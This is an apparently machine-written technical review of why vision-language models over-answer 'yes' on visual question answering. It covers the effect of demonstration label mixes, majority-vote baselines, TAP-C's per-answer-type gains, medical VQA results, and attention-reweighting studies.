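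The experiment measured how often models gave a positive answer, which is effectively a yes-rate. This rate doesn't separate response bias (*c*) from sensitivity (d′). But the models gave more positive answers to the same images when only the mix of labels in the demonstrations changed, probably because their threshold for a positive answer shifted.

A second experiment varied how common each answer was within groups of patients. When the prompt contained more malignant examples among patients with dark skin than among patients with light skin, the models judged lesions on dark skin malignant more often, and the gap between the groups' average predictions reached 30 percentage points. In the X-rays, where the groups were men and women, the largest gap was about 10 points. It may have been smaller because the models identified a patient's sex far less accurately than skin type.

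The group result matters for VQA because a prompt with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers can still be unbalanced within each kind of question. Goyal and colleagues identified the same problem in training data with equal totals of the two answers.

Equal frequencies within groups didn't remove every side effect either. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o treated the two skin-tone groups nearly alike, but after demonstrations with the same malignancy rate in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Xu and colleagues didn't find out why.

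### The evidence on VQAv2 is indirect

Medical images differ greatly from everyday photographs, and the models may have relied on the label mix because the images were hard to interpret. The closest result on ordinary VQA comes from Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), who also tested IDEFICS-9B in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* They replaced each demonstration's question with a random one and kept its image and answer. On VQAv2, this lowered accuracy from 53.33 to 46.80 with four demonstrations and from 55.93 to 33.92 with 32.

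Demonstrations that made no sense often led the model to answer "no". Bertini Baldassini and colleagues call "no" the most frequent answer in the dataset, but Goyal and colleagues identified "yes" as the most common training answer in VQAv2, so frequency may not be the reason.

Awal and colleagues report that many models defaulted to "yes" on questions made from Winoground, but that test included no demonstrations. A model got credit only if it correctly answered all four questions about a pair of images and their captions. Random guessing would score 6.25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero. Every model except one version of BLIP-2 scored 2.5% or less.

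The claim that a "yes"-heavy prompt causes a yes bias on VQAv2 is therefore inferred from other tasks. POPE questions would allow a direct test, because the same photograph can supply a "yes" example about a present object or a "no" example about an absent one. An evaluator could keep the photographs in a four-example prompt fixed, vary the number of "yes" examples from zero to four, and record *H* and *F* for each number. If the frequency of "yes" examples only moves the threshold for answering "yes", *c* should fall as they are added and d′ should stay the same.

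### Voting over similar demonstrations

Many few-shot systems choose demonstrations that resemble the question instead of drawing them at random. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues retrieved examples with CLIP, adding the similarity of the images to the similarity of the texts, and placed the most similar example last. They then compared IDEFICS-9B with a rule that only counts the retrieved answers, giving more weight to closer examples:

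$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i:\,R_i = R} e^{S_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer in demonstration *i*, and $S_i$ is that demonstration's similarity to the new question. The rule uses the new image only through its similarity to the demonstrations.

Two of the tasks have only two possible answers. In Hateful Memes, the model must decide whether a meme is hateful, and in Rendered SST-2, it sees a picture of a sentence and must decide whether the sentiment is positive or negative. "Balanced" in the table means the prompt had an equal number of demonstrations with each label.

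| Accuracy (%) | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful Memes** | | | |
| Model, random | 50.6 | 52.0 | 53.8 |
| Model, random, balanced | 53.3 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Model, similar | 60.5 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| Model, similar, balanced | 54.6 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| Weighted vote | 63.0 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| **Rendered SST-2** | | | |
| Model, random | 56.4 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Model, random, balanced | 57.1 | 58.1 | 58.9 |
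| Model, similar | 75.8 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| Model, similar, balanced | 61.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Weighted vote | 92.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

The model was barely better than chance at recognizing hateful memes when the prompt contained random examples. Similar examples raised its accuracy by about 10 points, but simply taking the most common answer among those examples did about as well. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly taking a majority vote.

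That description is a little too simple. On SST-2 with four examples, the vote beat the model by more than 16 points, so the model's behavior was at best a rough approximation of a vote. The order of the examples also mattered, which it wouldn't in a plain vote. Placing the most similar example first instead of last lowered SST-2 accuracy by between 12 and 17 points. The model evidently gave extra weight to the last examples, so on a yes/no question the answer just before the query may count for more than the first.

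On VQAv2 as a whole, the vote scored 43.1 with 16 examples, while the model scored 56.3 with the same examples. This gap is expected, because a vote can't produce an open-ended answer that isn't in the prompt. The vote might still do well on yes/no questions, which the study doesn't score separately. But VQAv2 often pairs a question with two similar photographs that have different answers, so similar examples should be a less reliable guide there. With 16 examples, choosing them only by the similarity of their questions gave a VQAv2 accuracy of 52.4, lower than the 55.4 from choosing them at random.

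The model was able to use the answers in its prompt. In one test, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues chose examples whose answers matched the correct one, so a question with the answer "yes" came with only "yes" examples. Accuracy rose well above that of the other methods. Four random yes/no examples would all have the opposite of the correct answer in one prompt out of 16.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, reversed the answers in the demonstrations, so that a question such as "Are there two cats in the image?" came with the wrong answer. Small models didn't follow the reversal when the demonstrations were random, but they did when the demonstrations were worded like the new question. These models may have learned the reversed rule, or they may simply have copied the answers to the questions most like the new one.

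### Why balancing lowered accuracy

Averaged over both tasks and four prompt sizes, using equal numbers of each label raised accuracy by 1.4 points with random examples and lowered it by 6.9 points with similar ones. (These averages are from the study's table; its text gives slightly different ones.) The loss alone does not show that balancing demonstrations is a bad idea.

Balancing the labels has opposite effects in the two cases because the share of each label is informative only when the examples are similar to the new image. When examples are random, any influence the share has on the answer is noise, which balancing removes. When examples are similar, balancing removes useful information, because a meme that resembles eight hateful memes is more likely to be hateful. It also requires the evaluator to skip close examples with the common label and use more distant ones with the rare label.

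So the drop in accuracy with equal labels shows that the label mix was useful for guessing the answer, but not that the model understood the images better with unequal labels. A vote that never examined the new image for hateful content was about as accurate. Keeping the unequal mix may be reasonable if only correct labels matter, but a test of whether a model understands images should use equal labels, even if the score falls. The drop didn't occur in every case, since equal labels made no difference with 32 examples on SST-2.

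### A vector that decodes to "No" and "Yes"

*LIVE* also counted yes/no answers to other types of questions, which involve a different failure. These answers came from a method called a task vector, which condenses demonstrations so that the model doesn't have to process them every time. The method runs the model on 32 solved examples and a dummy question, then saves the numbers that represent the last token in a middle layer. For each new question, it leaves out the examples and replaces the last token's numbers in that layer with the saved ones.

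With this vector, IDEFICS-9B answered 111 Number or Other questions with "yes" or "no", compared with 5 when it had neither the vector nor examples. *LIVE* also translated the vector into the ten words it most strongly promotes. The first two are "No" and "Yes", and five of the ten are forms of those words. One interpretation is that the vector kept the most common answers from the examples but lost the distinction between kinds of question.

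The translation is weak evidence for that interpretation, though. Another condensing method in the same comparison also produced a vector that favors "no" and "yes", but it led to only 4 such answers. It instead gave more than 2,500 meaningless replies.

Such answers don't indicate a yes bias. "No" is the wrong type of answer to "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?", and a model could often make that error without favoring "yes" or "no" on yes/no questions. The count of 111 doesn't separate "yes" from "no", and the vector's top word is "No", so neither gives a reason to expect a lean toward "yes".

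The failure was also fairly rare. A sample of 10,000 VQAv2 questions contains about 6,200 Number and Other questions, so the 111 failures make up less than 2% of them. Correcting all 111 would have added at most 1.1 points to the overall score, but the task vector scored 12.5 points below ordinary prompting with 32 examples. *LIVE* doesn't report how often ordinary prompting failed this way, so the condensing step, rather than the demonstrations themselves, may cause the problem.

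### Demonstrations that helped models use the image

Most of these results suggest that demonstrations do little to improve how models use the image, but larger and newer models are a clear exception. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models images that contradict patterns learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Without demonstrations, a model may answer "2" when asked to count the legs, because peacocks normally have two.

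The study covers five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's color, naming a road sign's shape, and judging an object's direction or its position relative to another object. Each task has five or six possible answers. Wang and colleagues spread the demonstrations as evenly as they could across these answers and mixed ordinary images with contradictory ones. Every demonstration came from the same task as the question, unlike random VQA examples, which can be about anything.

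With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The 32B version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the contradictory images and fell by 1.6 on the ordinary ones. This suggests that the demonstrations did more than teach the format, which should have raised accuracy on both kinds of image, at least where the model had room to improve. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradictory images.

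Even when demonstrations contain an equal mix of labels, the frequency of those labels can affect a model's answers. If a model strongly favors two or four as the number of legs on an animal, a prompt where one, three and five are just as common could lead it to give those unusual answers more often without relying more on the image it is asked about. A control experiment with Qwen3-VL 32B tests this by keeping the questions and answers in the demonstrations and replacing their images with blank ones.

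| Accuracy (%), Qwen3-VL 32B | No examples | 16 examples | 16 examples, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Color | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 |

With blank images, accuracy on all three tasks fell below its level without examples, so neither the format nor the label frequencies can explain the gain. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in 2023. The newer models may be better at connecting examples with images, or examples from a single narrow task may make the connection easier to learn. Testing the same models with random VQA examples would help separate these explanations.

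The control didn't include the direction task, where the frequency explanation is hardest to rule out. In that task, all the contradictory images show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The prompt always contained at least two examples of each, so some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer "up" or "down".

Shuffling the answers also affected large and small models differently. On simple images of shapes and colors, 32 examples with shuffled answers lowered the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B model's only from 63.7% to 63.4%. Evidently the large model used the link between image and answer, while the small one mostly ignored it. Demonstrations could also make small models much less accurate. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without examples but averaged 23.3% with 16, and its accuracy varied widely between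 sets of examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the very long prompts may be responsible.

None of the five tasks had yes/no answers. "Does this peacock have two legs?" requires the same visual check, but eight "yes" and eight "no" examples might also move a biased threshold toward the middle. Accuracy alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from better visual checking and how much from the threshold shift. On images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where expectations about animals don't interfere, demonstrations helped with some counts and hurt with others. They seem to help a model use visual information it can already detect, so a model with a d′ near zero, like MCB before its balanced training, would probably gain little from them except a different threshold.

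## Why open-ended questions gain more from a few examples

Few papers on few-shot VQA break their scores down by answer type. Song and colleagues did so in 2022, when they tested TAP-C, their method of answering questions with CLIP, at five training sizes. As the number of examples grew, accuracy on Other questions nearly doubled, while accuracy on Yes/No questions rose by about two points.

TAP-C's best overall score on VQAv2 is 50.18, about 26 points below that of a 2026 method tuned on 1,000 examples. But TAP-C uses separate models for language and vision, which makes it easier to trace where the gain came from.

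### How TAP-C uses its examples

TAP-C uses T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, to turn each question into a statement with a gap. T5's input includes a few handwritten conversions of questions with the same opening words. If T5's confidence in its output is low, a rule-based grammar parser supplies the statement instead.

T5, which does not receive the photograph, then keeps the 200 answers that best fill the gap. CLIP picks the completed statement whose vector has the largest dot product with the photograph's vector.

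For yes/no questions, TAP-C uses T5 to write one positive and one negative statement, such as "This looks like a happy occasion" and "This does not look like a happy occasion", and CLIP picks the one that fits the photograph better. This method doesn't use a blank to fill in or a list of candidate answers.

Song and colleagues call this version zero-shot, although it relies on handwritten sample conversions. For few-shot tuning, they draw K examples for each of their 195 classes, so K = 32 gives 6,240 examples. Training adjusts CLIP's bias and normalization terms to raise the score of the statement with the correct answer relative to the other statements.

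T5 also uses the examples when it selects its 200 candidate answers. Its prompt includes up to 16 completed statements made from examples of the same question type. A few-shot gain can therefore come from a better-tuned CLIP or from a better list of candidate answers.

### Which questions supplied the gain

These are the ViT-B/16 scores on the VQAv2 validation set:

| Examples per class | Yes/No | Number | Other | Overall |
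|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.38 | 20.95 | 18.55 | 38.72 |
| 1 | 71.03 | 29.72 | 25.73 | 43.27 |
| 4 | 71.53 | 31.40 | 28.36 | 44.98 |
| 16 | 73.05 | 31.46 | 32.13 | 47.42 |
| 32 | 73.60 | 32.55 | 35.02 | 49.19 |

Going from no examples to 32 per class raised the score by 2.22 points on Yes/No questions, 11.60 on Number questions and 16.47 on Other questions. Weighted by each type's share of the questions, these gains contribute 0.83, 1.52 and 8.12 points to the overall gain of 10.47, so Other questions account for 78% of it and Yes/No questions for 8%. The larger Res50x16 version shows the same pattern, gaining 1.86 points on Yes/No questions and 19.13 on Other questions.

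The timing of the gains also differs by answer type. The Number score made three quarters of its gain with the first example per class. Song and colleagues report that CLIP counts poorly, so this early jump may have come mostly from learning which numbers people tend to give. The Yes/No score fell slightly at first, and nearly all of its gain came after the fourth example per class. The Other score rose throughout.

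A shortage of yes/no examples can't explain the difference, since at K = 32 Yes/No had about 2,080 examples, the same as Other.

### How much room each type had

Yes/No started at 71.38 and had 28.62 points left to gain, while Other had 81.45. Yes/No gained 7.8% of its available points, Number 14.7% and Other 20.2%. If Other had also gained 7.8% of its available points, it would have risen by 6.3 points instead of 16.5. The high starting point on Yes/No therefore accounts for about 4 of the 14 points that separate the Yes/No and Other gains.

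A perfect score may be the wrong target, however, because annotators disagree more about open-ended answers. The score of a fully supervised model is more realistic. Song and colleagues list one such model, MCAN, which scored 86.82 on Yes/No, 53.26 on Number and 60.72 on Other, but those scores are for test-dev, which has different questions from the validation set. *Check It Again* (Si, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives validation-set scores for two fully trained models, UpDn and LXMERT. The table shows how much of the gap to each target TAP-C closed between K = 0 and K = 32.

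| Target | Yes/No | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| MCAN, test-dev | 14% | 36% | 39% |
| LXMERT, validation | 12% | 32% | 35% |
| UpDn, validation | 23% | 55% | 44% |

Yes/No accuracy closed the smallest share of the gap to every target. MCAN was tested on a different split, but this hardly matters here because the comparison with LXMERT on the validation questions gives much the same result.

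TAP-C's Yes/No score before tuning also makes the model look better than it was. Always answering "yes", without looking at the image, scores about 62 on these questions, only about 9 points below the untuned model. TAP-C closed 34% of the gap between that baseline and LXMERT's 89.31 before tuning, and 42% after. On Other questions, where the baseline is about 1 and LXMERT scored 65.14, it closed 27% of the gap before tuning and 53% after.

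By this measure, TAP-C began with about as much left to learn on yes/no questions as on open-ended ones, but the examples helped it much less on the yes/no questions.

### Examples as a source of possible answers

Song and colleagues separated the two uses of the examples by tuning CLIP as before but having T5 filter the answers without seeing any examples. At K = 32, Other fell from 35.02 to 26.95, while Number barely changed (32.55 to 32.52) and Yes/No stayed at 73.60. The zero-shot score on Other was 18.55, so tuning CLIP contributed 8.40 points of the gain and showing T5 the examples contributed the remaining 8.07.

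| Examples per class | Gain from tuning CLIP | Further gain from showing T5 the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 6.72 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 6.53 | 7.05 |
| 32 | 8.40 | 8.07 |

With one example per class, nearly all the improvement came from T5, which doesn't process the image. The list of candidate answers was either more likely to include the right answer or included fewer plausible wrong ones. Tuning CLIP contributed almost nothing at this point, but its contribution grew with each increase in K, the number of examples per class.

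T5 can learn what form an answer should take from the text of a few examples. Grammatically, "The cheese on the pizza is ..." could end with "melted", "good", "on top" or "mozzarella". A few completed statements from questions with the same opening suggest that annotators usually name a kind of thing in one word. T5 can then favor answers like "mozzarella" without knowing anything about this pizza.

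For "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and TAP-C already has a statement for each, so T5 has nothing to filter. This is why the Yes/No score did not change, and it would have stayed the same with any examples. Number answers go through the filter, but T5 presumably already keeps the common numbers for "There are ... rolls in the picture".

The gain on Other is 14.3 points larger than the gain on Yes/No, and these results roughly show why. The examples shown to T5 account for 8.1 points of the difference. Other's greater room for improvement accounts for another 4.1, assuming tuning closes the same share of the distance to 100 on both types. The remaining 2.1 points are unexplained. For the Res50x16 version, the corresponding figures are 9.1, 3.5 and 4.7 points. The split depends on the assumption about tuning, but in both versions the candidate list matters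 more than the starting score.

One possible reason for the remainder is that the two yes/no statements are nearly identical. Song and colleagues found that CLIP is poor at distinguishing small differences in meaning. When asked what the man in the background was doing, every version they tested described the man in the foreground. "This boat has an engine" and "This boat has no engine" differ by one word, and tuning only bias and normalization terms may not be enough to separate them.

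Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A small sample leaves out most answers of the Other type, so each additional example can reveal a new one, while yes/no questions have only two answers to reveal. This fits the steady rise on Other, though the immediate jump from T5's first examples suggests that learning the usual form of an answer also matters.

Results that Song and colleagues quote for Frozen, an earlier seven-billion-parameter model, also suggest that some gains don't depend on the image. Frozen's overall score rose from 29.50 with no examples to 35.70 with one. A version that received blacked-out images scored 33.50 with one example, still higher than the normal version's score with no examples. These totals don't separate answer types, but part of the first example's benefit evidently came from text.

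### The Yes/No gain that came before the first example

Narrowing the possible answers does help on Yes/No questions, but TAP-C does this before it uses any examples, so the improvement isn't counted as a gain from them. With the generic question-and-answer template, the ViT-B/16 version scored 53.89 on Yes/No. Converting questions into statements and offering only "yes" and "no" raised the score to 71.38. This gain of 17.5 points is eight times what the 6,240 examples later added.

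*Check It Again* tests the short list more closely, using a fully trained system. An ordinary VQA model first selects candidate answers, and a second model ranks them by how well the image supports each one when combined with the question. Si and colleagues then added a small classifier that recognizes yes/no questions from their wording with about 97% accuracy, and limited those questions to one or two candidates. Yes/No accuracy rose from 70.91 to 83.20, while Number rose by 0.03 and Other by 0.61.

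They measured this on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and testing, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary VQAv2. The result still shows how much accuracy on yes/no questions can drop when a model can choose irrelevant answers besides "yes" and "no". A system that already excludes those answers by design, as TAP-C does, can't gain from a few examples by learning to exclude them.

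The examples also did little for TAP-C without the language steps. When Song and colleagues went back to the generic template and tuned CLIP on all 6,240 examples, the ViT-B/16 version's overall score rose only from 21.40 to 23.76, which is still below the 24.04 from always answering "yes".

### Why one study removed its yes/no questions

Small samples create another difficulty for yes/no questions. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) also turn questions into statements in *Declaration-based Prompt Tuning for Visual Question Answering*. Their model fills the gap in each statement with likely answers, then checks which completed statement matches the image. They tested it with 1 to 128 training examples and five random draws on GQA, a dataset in which a program generates questions from descriptions of real photographs.

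Liu and colleagues removed every yes/no question before drawing the few-shot samples. In GQA, 18.81% of questions are answered "yes" and 17.47% "no", and they report that this large group made the baseline's accuracy vary by about 8%.

Their baseline puts a new, untrained answer classifier on top of the model. Suppose such a classifier gets a single example and learns only to repeat its answer. If the example's answer is "yes", the classifier scores 18.81% on a test with GQA's mix of answers. If it is "no", the score is 17.47%. If it is "left" or "shirt", the score is close to zero. Treating those other scores as exactly zero, the standard deviation over many draws is

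$$\sqrt{0.1881 \times 18.81^2 + 0.1747 \times 17.47^2 - 6.59^2} \approx 8.7 \text{ points}$$

where 6.59 is the average score. This is close to the reported figure, though Liu and colleagues don't specify the sample size behind their 8% or whether it is a standard deviation. In this example, the spread depends hardly at all on whether the draw favors "yes" or "no", since repeating either word scores about 18%. Most of it comes from whether the sample happens to contain a yes/no question.

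Once a model has learned to answer such questions with "yes" or "no", the remaining problem is the balance between the two words in its examples. If both answers are equally common in the pool, 29% of samples with eight yes/no examples split six to two or more unevenly. If a weak model with a d′ of 1 treats a split of six "yes" to two "no" as the true share of "yes", its yes-rate on a balanced test rises to 84% and its accuracy falls from 69% to 61%. This loss is much larger than the three points that a model with a d′ of 2 lost to the same skew, because a model with weaker evidence relies more on the share it expects.

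A skewed set of examples in a prompt affects only the questions asked with that prompt, but tuning on such a set puts the skew in the model's weights, so it affects every question.

TAP-C's sampling only partly avoids this, because it fixes the number of examples for each question type and answer type but doesn't balance "yes" against "no". With one example per class, the only yes/no example beginning with "is there" has to be either a "yes" or a "no". Song and colleagues report a single score for each setting and no measure of spread, so the 0.35-point drop on Yes/No at K = 1 could be due to chance in which examples were sampled.

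Removing yes/no questions made the few-shot comparison steadier but narrower. Liu and colleagues' method scored 36.6% without any training examples and beat the baseline by 31.8 to 37.4 points with 1 to 128 examples, but those gains don't measure performance on yes/no questions. Rewriting yes/no questions as sentences with a missing word probably wouldn't have helped much anyway, because the converter often leaves nothing but the missing word, as it does with "Are there any black gloves or hats?"

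The advantage of rewriting questions as statements mostly disappears with plenty of data. Training on the full balanced GQA data, including yes/no questions, reduced it to 2.87 points, and on VQAv2 it was 0.45 points. The statements seem to replace examples that would otherwise teach the model how to answer.

Newer work can control the sampling better. In their 2026 study of peacocks with the wrong number of legs, Wang and colleagues drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and number of shots and reported the standard deviation across sets. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points between draws, the standard error is still 3.6 points for an average over five draws and 2.5 points for an average over ten, both larger than TAP-C's entire gain on Yes/No.

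### Medical questions, where closed answers sometimes gain more

Medical VQA offers a more recent comparison because its benchmarks have separate scores for open and closed questions. Closed questions have a short list of possible answers, often only "yes" and "no". They are usually scored by accuracy, and open questions by recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the reply. A longer reply can raise recall, so a point of recall isn't quite equivalent to a point of accuracy.

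*MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds selected examples to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, without changing its weights. The system favors examples with the same type of scan and the same kind of answer as the new question. It answers three times, using a different set of up to six examples each time, and combines the answers. If they differ on whether an abnormality is present, it tries once more.

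*AMANDA* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of the examples themselves by comparing the same system with and without four solved examples. In this system, a medical model describes the image and answers follow-up questions, and GPT-4o uses its replies to reach a final answer. GPT-4o received the solved examples with captions instead of images.

The table shows the change in points. MedICL is compared with the best zero-shot score in each column, and AMANDA is compared with the same system without examples.

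| System and test | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| MedICL, VQA-RAD | +13.8 | +6.9 |
| MedICL, SLAKE | +11.7 | +12.1 |
| MedICL, PathVQA | +9.2 | +4.0 |
| AMANDA with LLaVA-Med-v1.5, VQA-RAD | −0.5 | +2.9 |
| AMANDA with LLaVA-Med-v1.5, SLAKE | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| AMANDA with Med-InstructBLIP, VQA-RAD | +5.7 | +5.5 |
| AMANDA with Med-InstructBLIP, SLAKE | +0.9 | +3.4 |
| AMANDA with Med-BLIVA, VQA-RAD | +3.8 | +5.9 |
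| AMANDA with Med-BLIVA, SLAKE | −0.5 | +0.5 |

MedICL mostly matches the TAP-C pattern, with open questions gaining more than closed ones in two of three tests. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of the demonstrations most directly in open answers. But closed questions gained slightly more on SLAKE, which doesn't fit that explanation. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations from any effect of the voting and the second attempt.

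In AMANDA, closed questions gained more than open questions in five of six comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 and 1.6 points. GPT-4o was already composing the final answers without examples, so it probably had little left to learn from them about the form of an answer. It could also copy the answer from a similar case, which is more likely to be right when there are only two possible answers.

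Neither explanation is certain, and the differences are small. The closed VQA-RAD scores are all multiples of 1/272, which suggests that the test has 272 closed questions and that the gain of 2.9 points is eight more correct answers. Neither study reports how often its models answered "yes", so some of the improvement on closed questions could have come from a better threshold for "yes".

### How far the pattern holds for recent models

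On general images, demonstrations no longer reliably improve scores on open-ended questions. Huang and colleagues tested six models on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images, and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Going from zero to eight demonstrations raised the score in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six.

| Accuracy (%) | TextVQA, 0 shots | TextVQA, 8 shots | OK-VQA, 0 shots | OK-VQA, 8 shots |
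|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.39 | 84.12 | 58.74 | 62.33 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 53.87 | 73.83 | 20.05 | 44.03 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 76.46 | 72.32 | 32.43 | 28.86 |

Llama-3.2's entire gain on TextVQA came from the first demonstration, which raised its score to 74.52. A jump of that size from one example suggests that the model could already read the text but had been answering in the wrong form. Qwen2.5-VL started at 85.39 and had little to learn about the form of the answers.

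If the form of an answer is the main problem, demonstrations should help with yes/no questions too. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) report that LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 27.65 overall on VQAv2 without demonstrations and 68.61 with eight. In a separate analysis of 1,585 questions, the model's most likely next token without demonstrations was a formatting marker in 99.1% of cases, so it rarely began with an answer of any type.

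The eight-shot score is reported only as a total, but the totals still limit what the Yes/No score could have been. Even if the model had matched the fully trained LXMERT on Number and Other, it would have needed about 77 on Yes/No to reach 68.61 overall. Without demonstrations, its Yes/No score was at most 74, and that high only if it scored zero on the other two types. So unless eight demonstrations took it past LXMERT on Number or Other, Yes/No improved as well, probably by far more than TAP-C's two points.

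Recent tuning methods rarely test yes/no questions separately. Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts and a connecting module for up to 30 steps on one to eight examples. Tuning raised average accuracy over putting the same examples in the prompt, from 53.3% to 77.9% at naming objects by invented names and from 9.6% to 47.7% at inferring an arithmetic operation. The other two tasks were counting objects and transcribing text. None of the four tasks has yes/no answers, so the study has no yes/no gain to compare with these.

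Ding and colleagues give a partial breakdown by answer type. Their method learns two vectors from 1,000 examples and adds them to the model's input. The "readout" vector goes to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the "context" vector goes to the rest, including the image. On 10,000 VQAv2 questions, with two base models, the method scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher on "Other" questions than every other trained method they compared, and it matched or beat them on Yes/No and Number. These results compare tuning methods, so they don't show how much each answer type gained over zero-shot.

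In a smaller experiment, one of those models, Idefics2, did improve substantially on yes/no questions. With only the readout vector, it answered "yes" to about 80% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and to 45% of those whose answer was "no". Adding the context vector lowered the 45% to 26% and left the 80% nearly unchanged. Balanced accuracy therefore rose from about 68% to 77%, d′ from about 0.97 to 1.49, and *c* from about −0.36 to −0.10.

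Ding and colleagues trained the two vectors together, so using one alone may understate what training for format alone could achieve. Even so, the added vector made Idefics2 both better at telling the two kinds of question apart and less likely to answer "yes". TAP-C's small gain on Yes/No therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on what examples can teach a model about yes/no questions.

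## What happens inside the model when it says yes

Knowing how training data and examples affect a model's answers doesn't show which step in the computation produces a wrong "yes". Researchers have proposed three explanations. The model may give too little attention to the image. It may give too much attention to uninformative tokens that come before the image. Or it may recognize what the image shows but still answer by a fixed preference.

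In every layer of the language model, attention gives each token information from the tokens before it, and attention weights set how much comes from each. When LLaVA-1.5 answers "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", it divides its attention among a system message, several hundred tokens for the photograph, and the question. Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on one of these leaves less for the others.

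### Yes/no wording and attention to the object

The best evidence that models neglect the image comes from asking for the same information in different ways. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned 10,000 GQA questions into open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. They measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace information from the image to the answer.

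The box around the relevant object received 19% of the attention with open-ended wording but only about 12% with yes/no wording. Total attention to the image also fell with yes/no wording, and more of it went to "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention although they carry little information. The difference appeared in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22. The wording of the question itself had about three times as much effect as an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

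Lower attention to the image might not hurt accuracy if yes/no questions are easier, so Fan and colleagues tested this by changing the attention weights while the model answered them. Raising total attention to the image to the level seen with open-ended questions added 2.7 points of accuracy on V*, a test of small details in large images, but only about 0.2 on GQA. Shifting attention to the relevant object without changing the total added 2.0 points on V* and 1.3 on GQA.

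These gains are small compared with the losses from changing the question format. Three models, including Qwen2.5-VL, each failed more than 15% of the GQA questions they had previously answered correctly when those questions became yes/no or multiple-choice. An adjustment that adds 1.3 points probably doesn't explain most of that loss, although Fan and colleagues consider attention the main cause. They also report accuracy but not yes-rates, so their experiment doesn't show whether neglecting the image makes a model answer "yes".

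### Moving attention away from the system tokens

Chan and colleagues attribute the bias toward "yes" to the tokens before the image. They call these tokens the system part of the input, which includes the system message and the marker that opens the input. They use "text" to mean only the user's question. Earlier studies had found that the system part often receives more than 70% of the attention, much of it through sink tokens.

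Their main experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B sets the system part's attention to zero and divides it between image and text in proportion to what each already had:

$$\alpha'_{\text{sys}} = 0, \qquad \alpha'_r = \alpha_r + \alpha_{\text{sys}}\,\frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_{\text{img}} + \alpha_{\text{text}}}, \quad r \in \{\text{img}, \text{text}\}$$

Here α is the attention a part of the input receives before the change, and α′ is the attention it receives after. Since the three shares add up to 1, the second formula simplifies to $\alpha_r / (1 - \alpha_{\text{sys}})$. If the system part had 70%, the image 20% and the text 10%, the image would end up with 67% and the text with 33%. Both shares grow by a factor of 3.3, so the ratio between them stays the same.

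Chan and colleagues' method makes this change only in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. When they tested it in the first 16 layers, it lowered accuracy on all six of their paired benchmarks, and in the next eight it brought no consistent gain.

In the last eight layers, the change cut the yes-rate on HallusionBench from 89.8% to 59.6% and raised paired accuracy from 9.8% to 19.1%. The correct answer is "yes" for 42.2% of HallusionBench questions. On Winoground, the yes-rate fell from 95.4% to 75.4% and paired accuracy rose from 7.4% to 19.5%. Deleting the system attention without reassigning it left the HallusionBench yes-rate at 89.3%, so the drop came from the extra attention to the image and the question.

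Most of the benefit came from more attention to the question. Moving all of the system part's attention to the text lowered the HallusionBench yes-rate to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 45.6% to 58.0%. Moving all of it to the image instead gave a yes-rate of 65.8% and an accuracy of 51.5%. Moving attention from the text to the image lowered the yes-rate only to 83.4%.

This is a problem for any explanation that blames only a shortage of attention to the image. Giving attention to the text produced higher accuracy than giving it to the image (67.5% against 65.6%) even on NaturalBench, which pairs the same caption with two different images. The advantage is therefore not limited to tests whose paired questions differ by a word.

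### Finer detail or a higher threshold

The same change lowered accuracy on MME from 79.0% to 72.8%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information each test requires. Many MME questions ask whether a photograph shows a certain landmark or type of scene, and an overall impression may be enough to answer them. The other paired tests depend on small differences. In their view, attention to the system part makes the model more likely to rely on a coarse summary of its input, and it answers "yes" by default when the summary isn't enough to answer the question.

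Two observations support them. On POPE, the change improved accuracy only on the adversarial split, where the absent objects asked about fit the scene and details matter most. It also made the model's internal representations of image and text less similar, which they interpret as less blending of the two. Average similarity fell from 0.127 to 0.087 on HallusionBench, but it fell just as much on MME, from 0.136 to 0.090, so lower similarity doesn't predict better answers.

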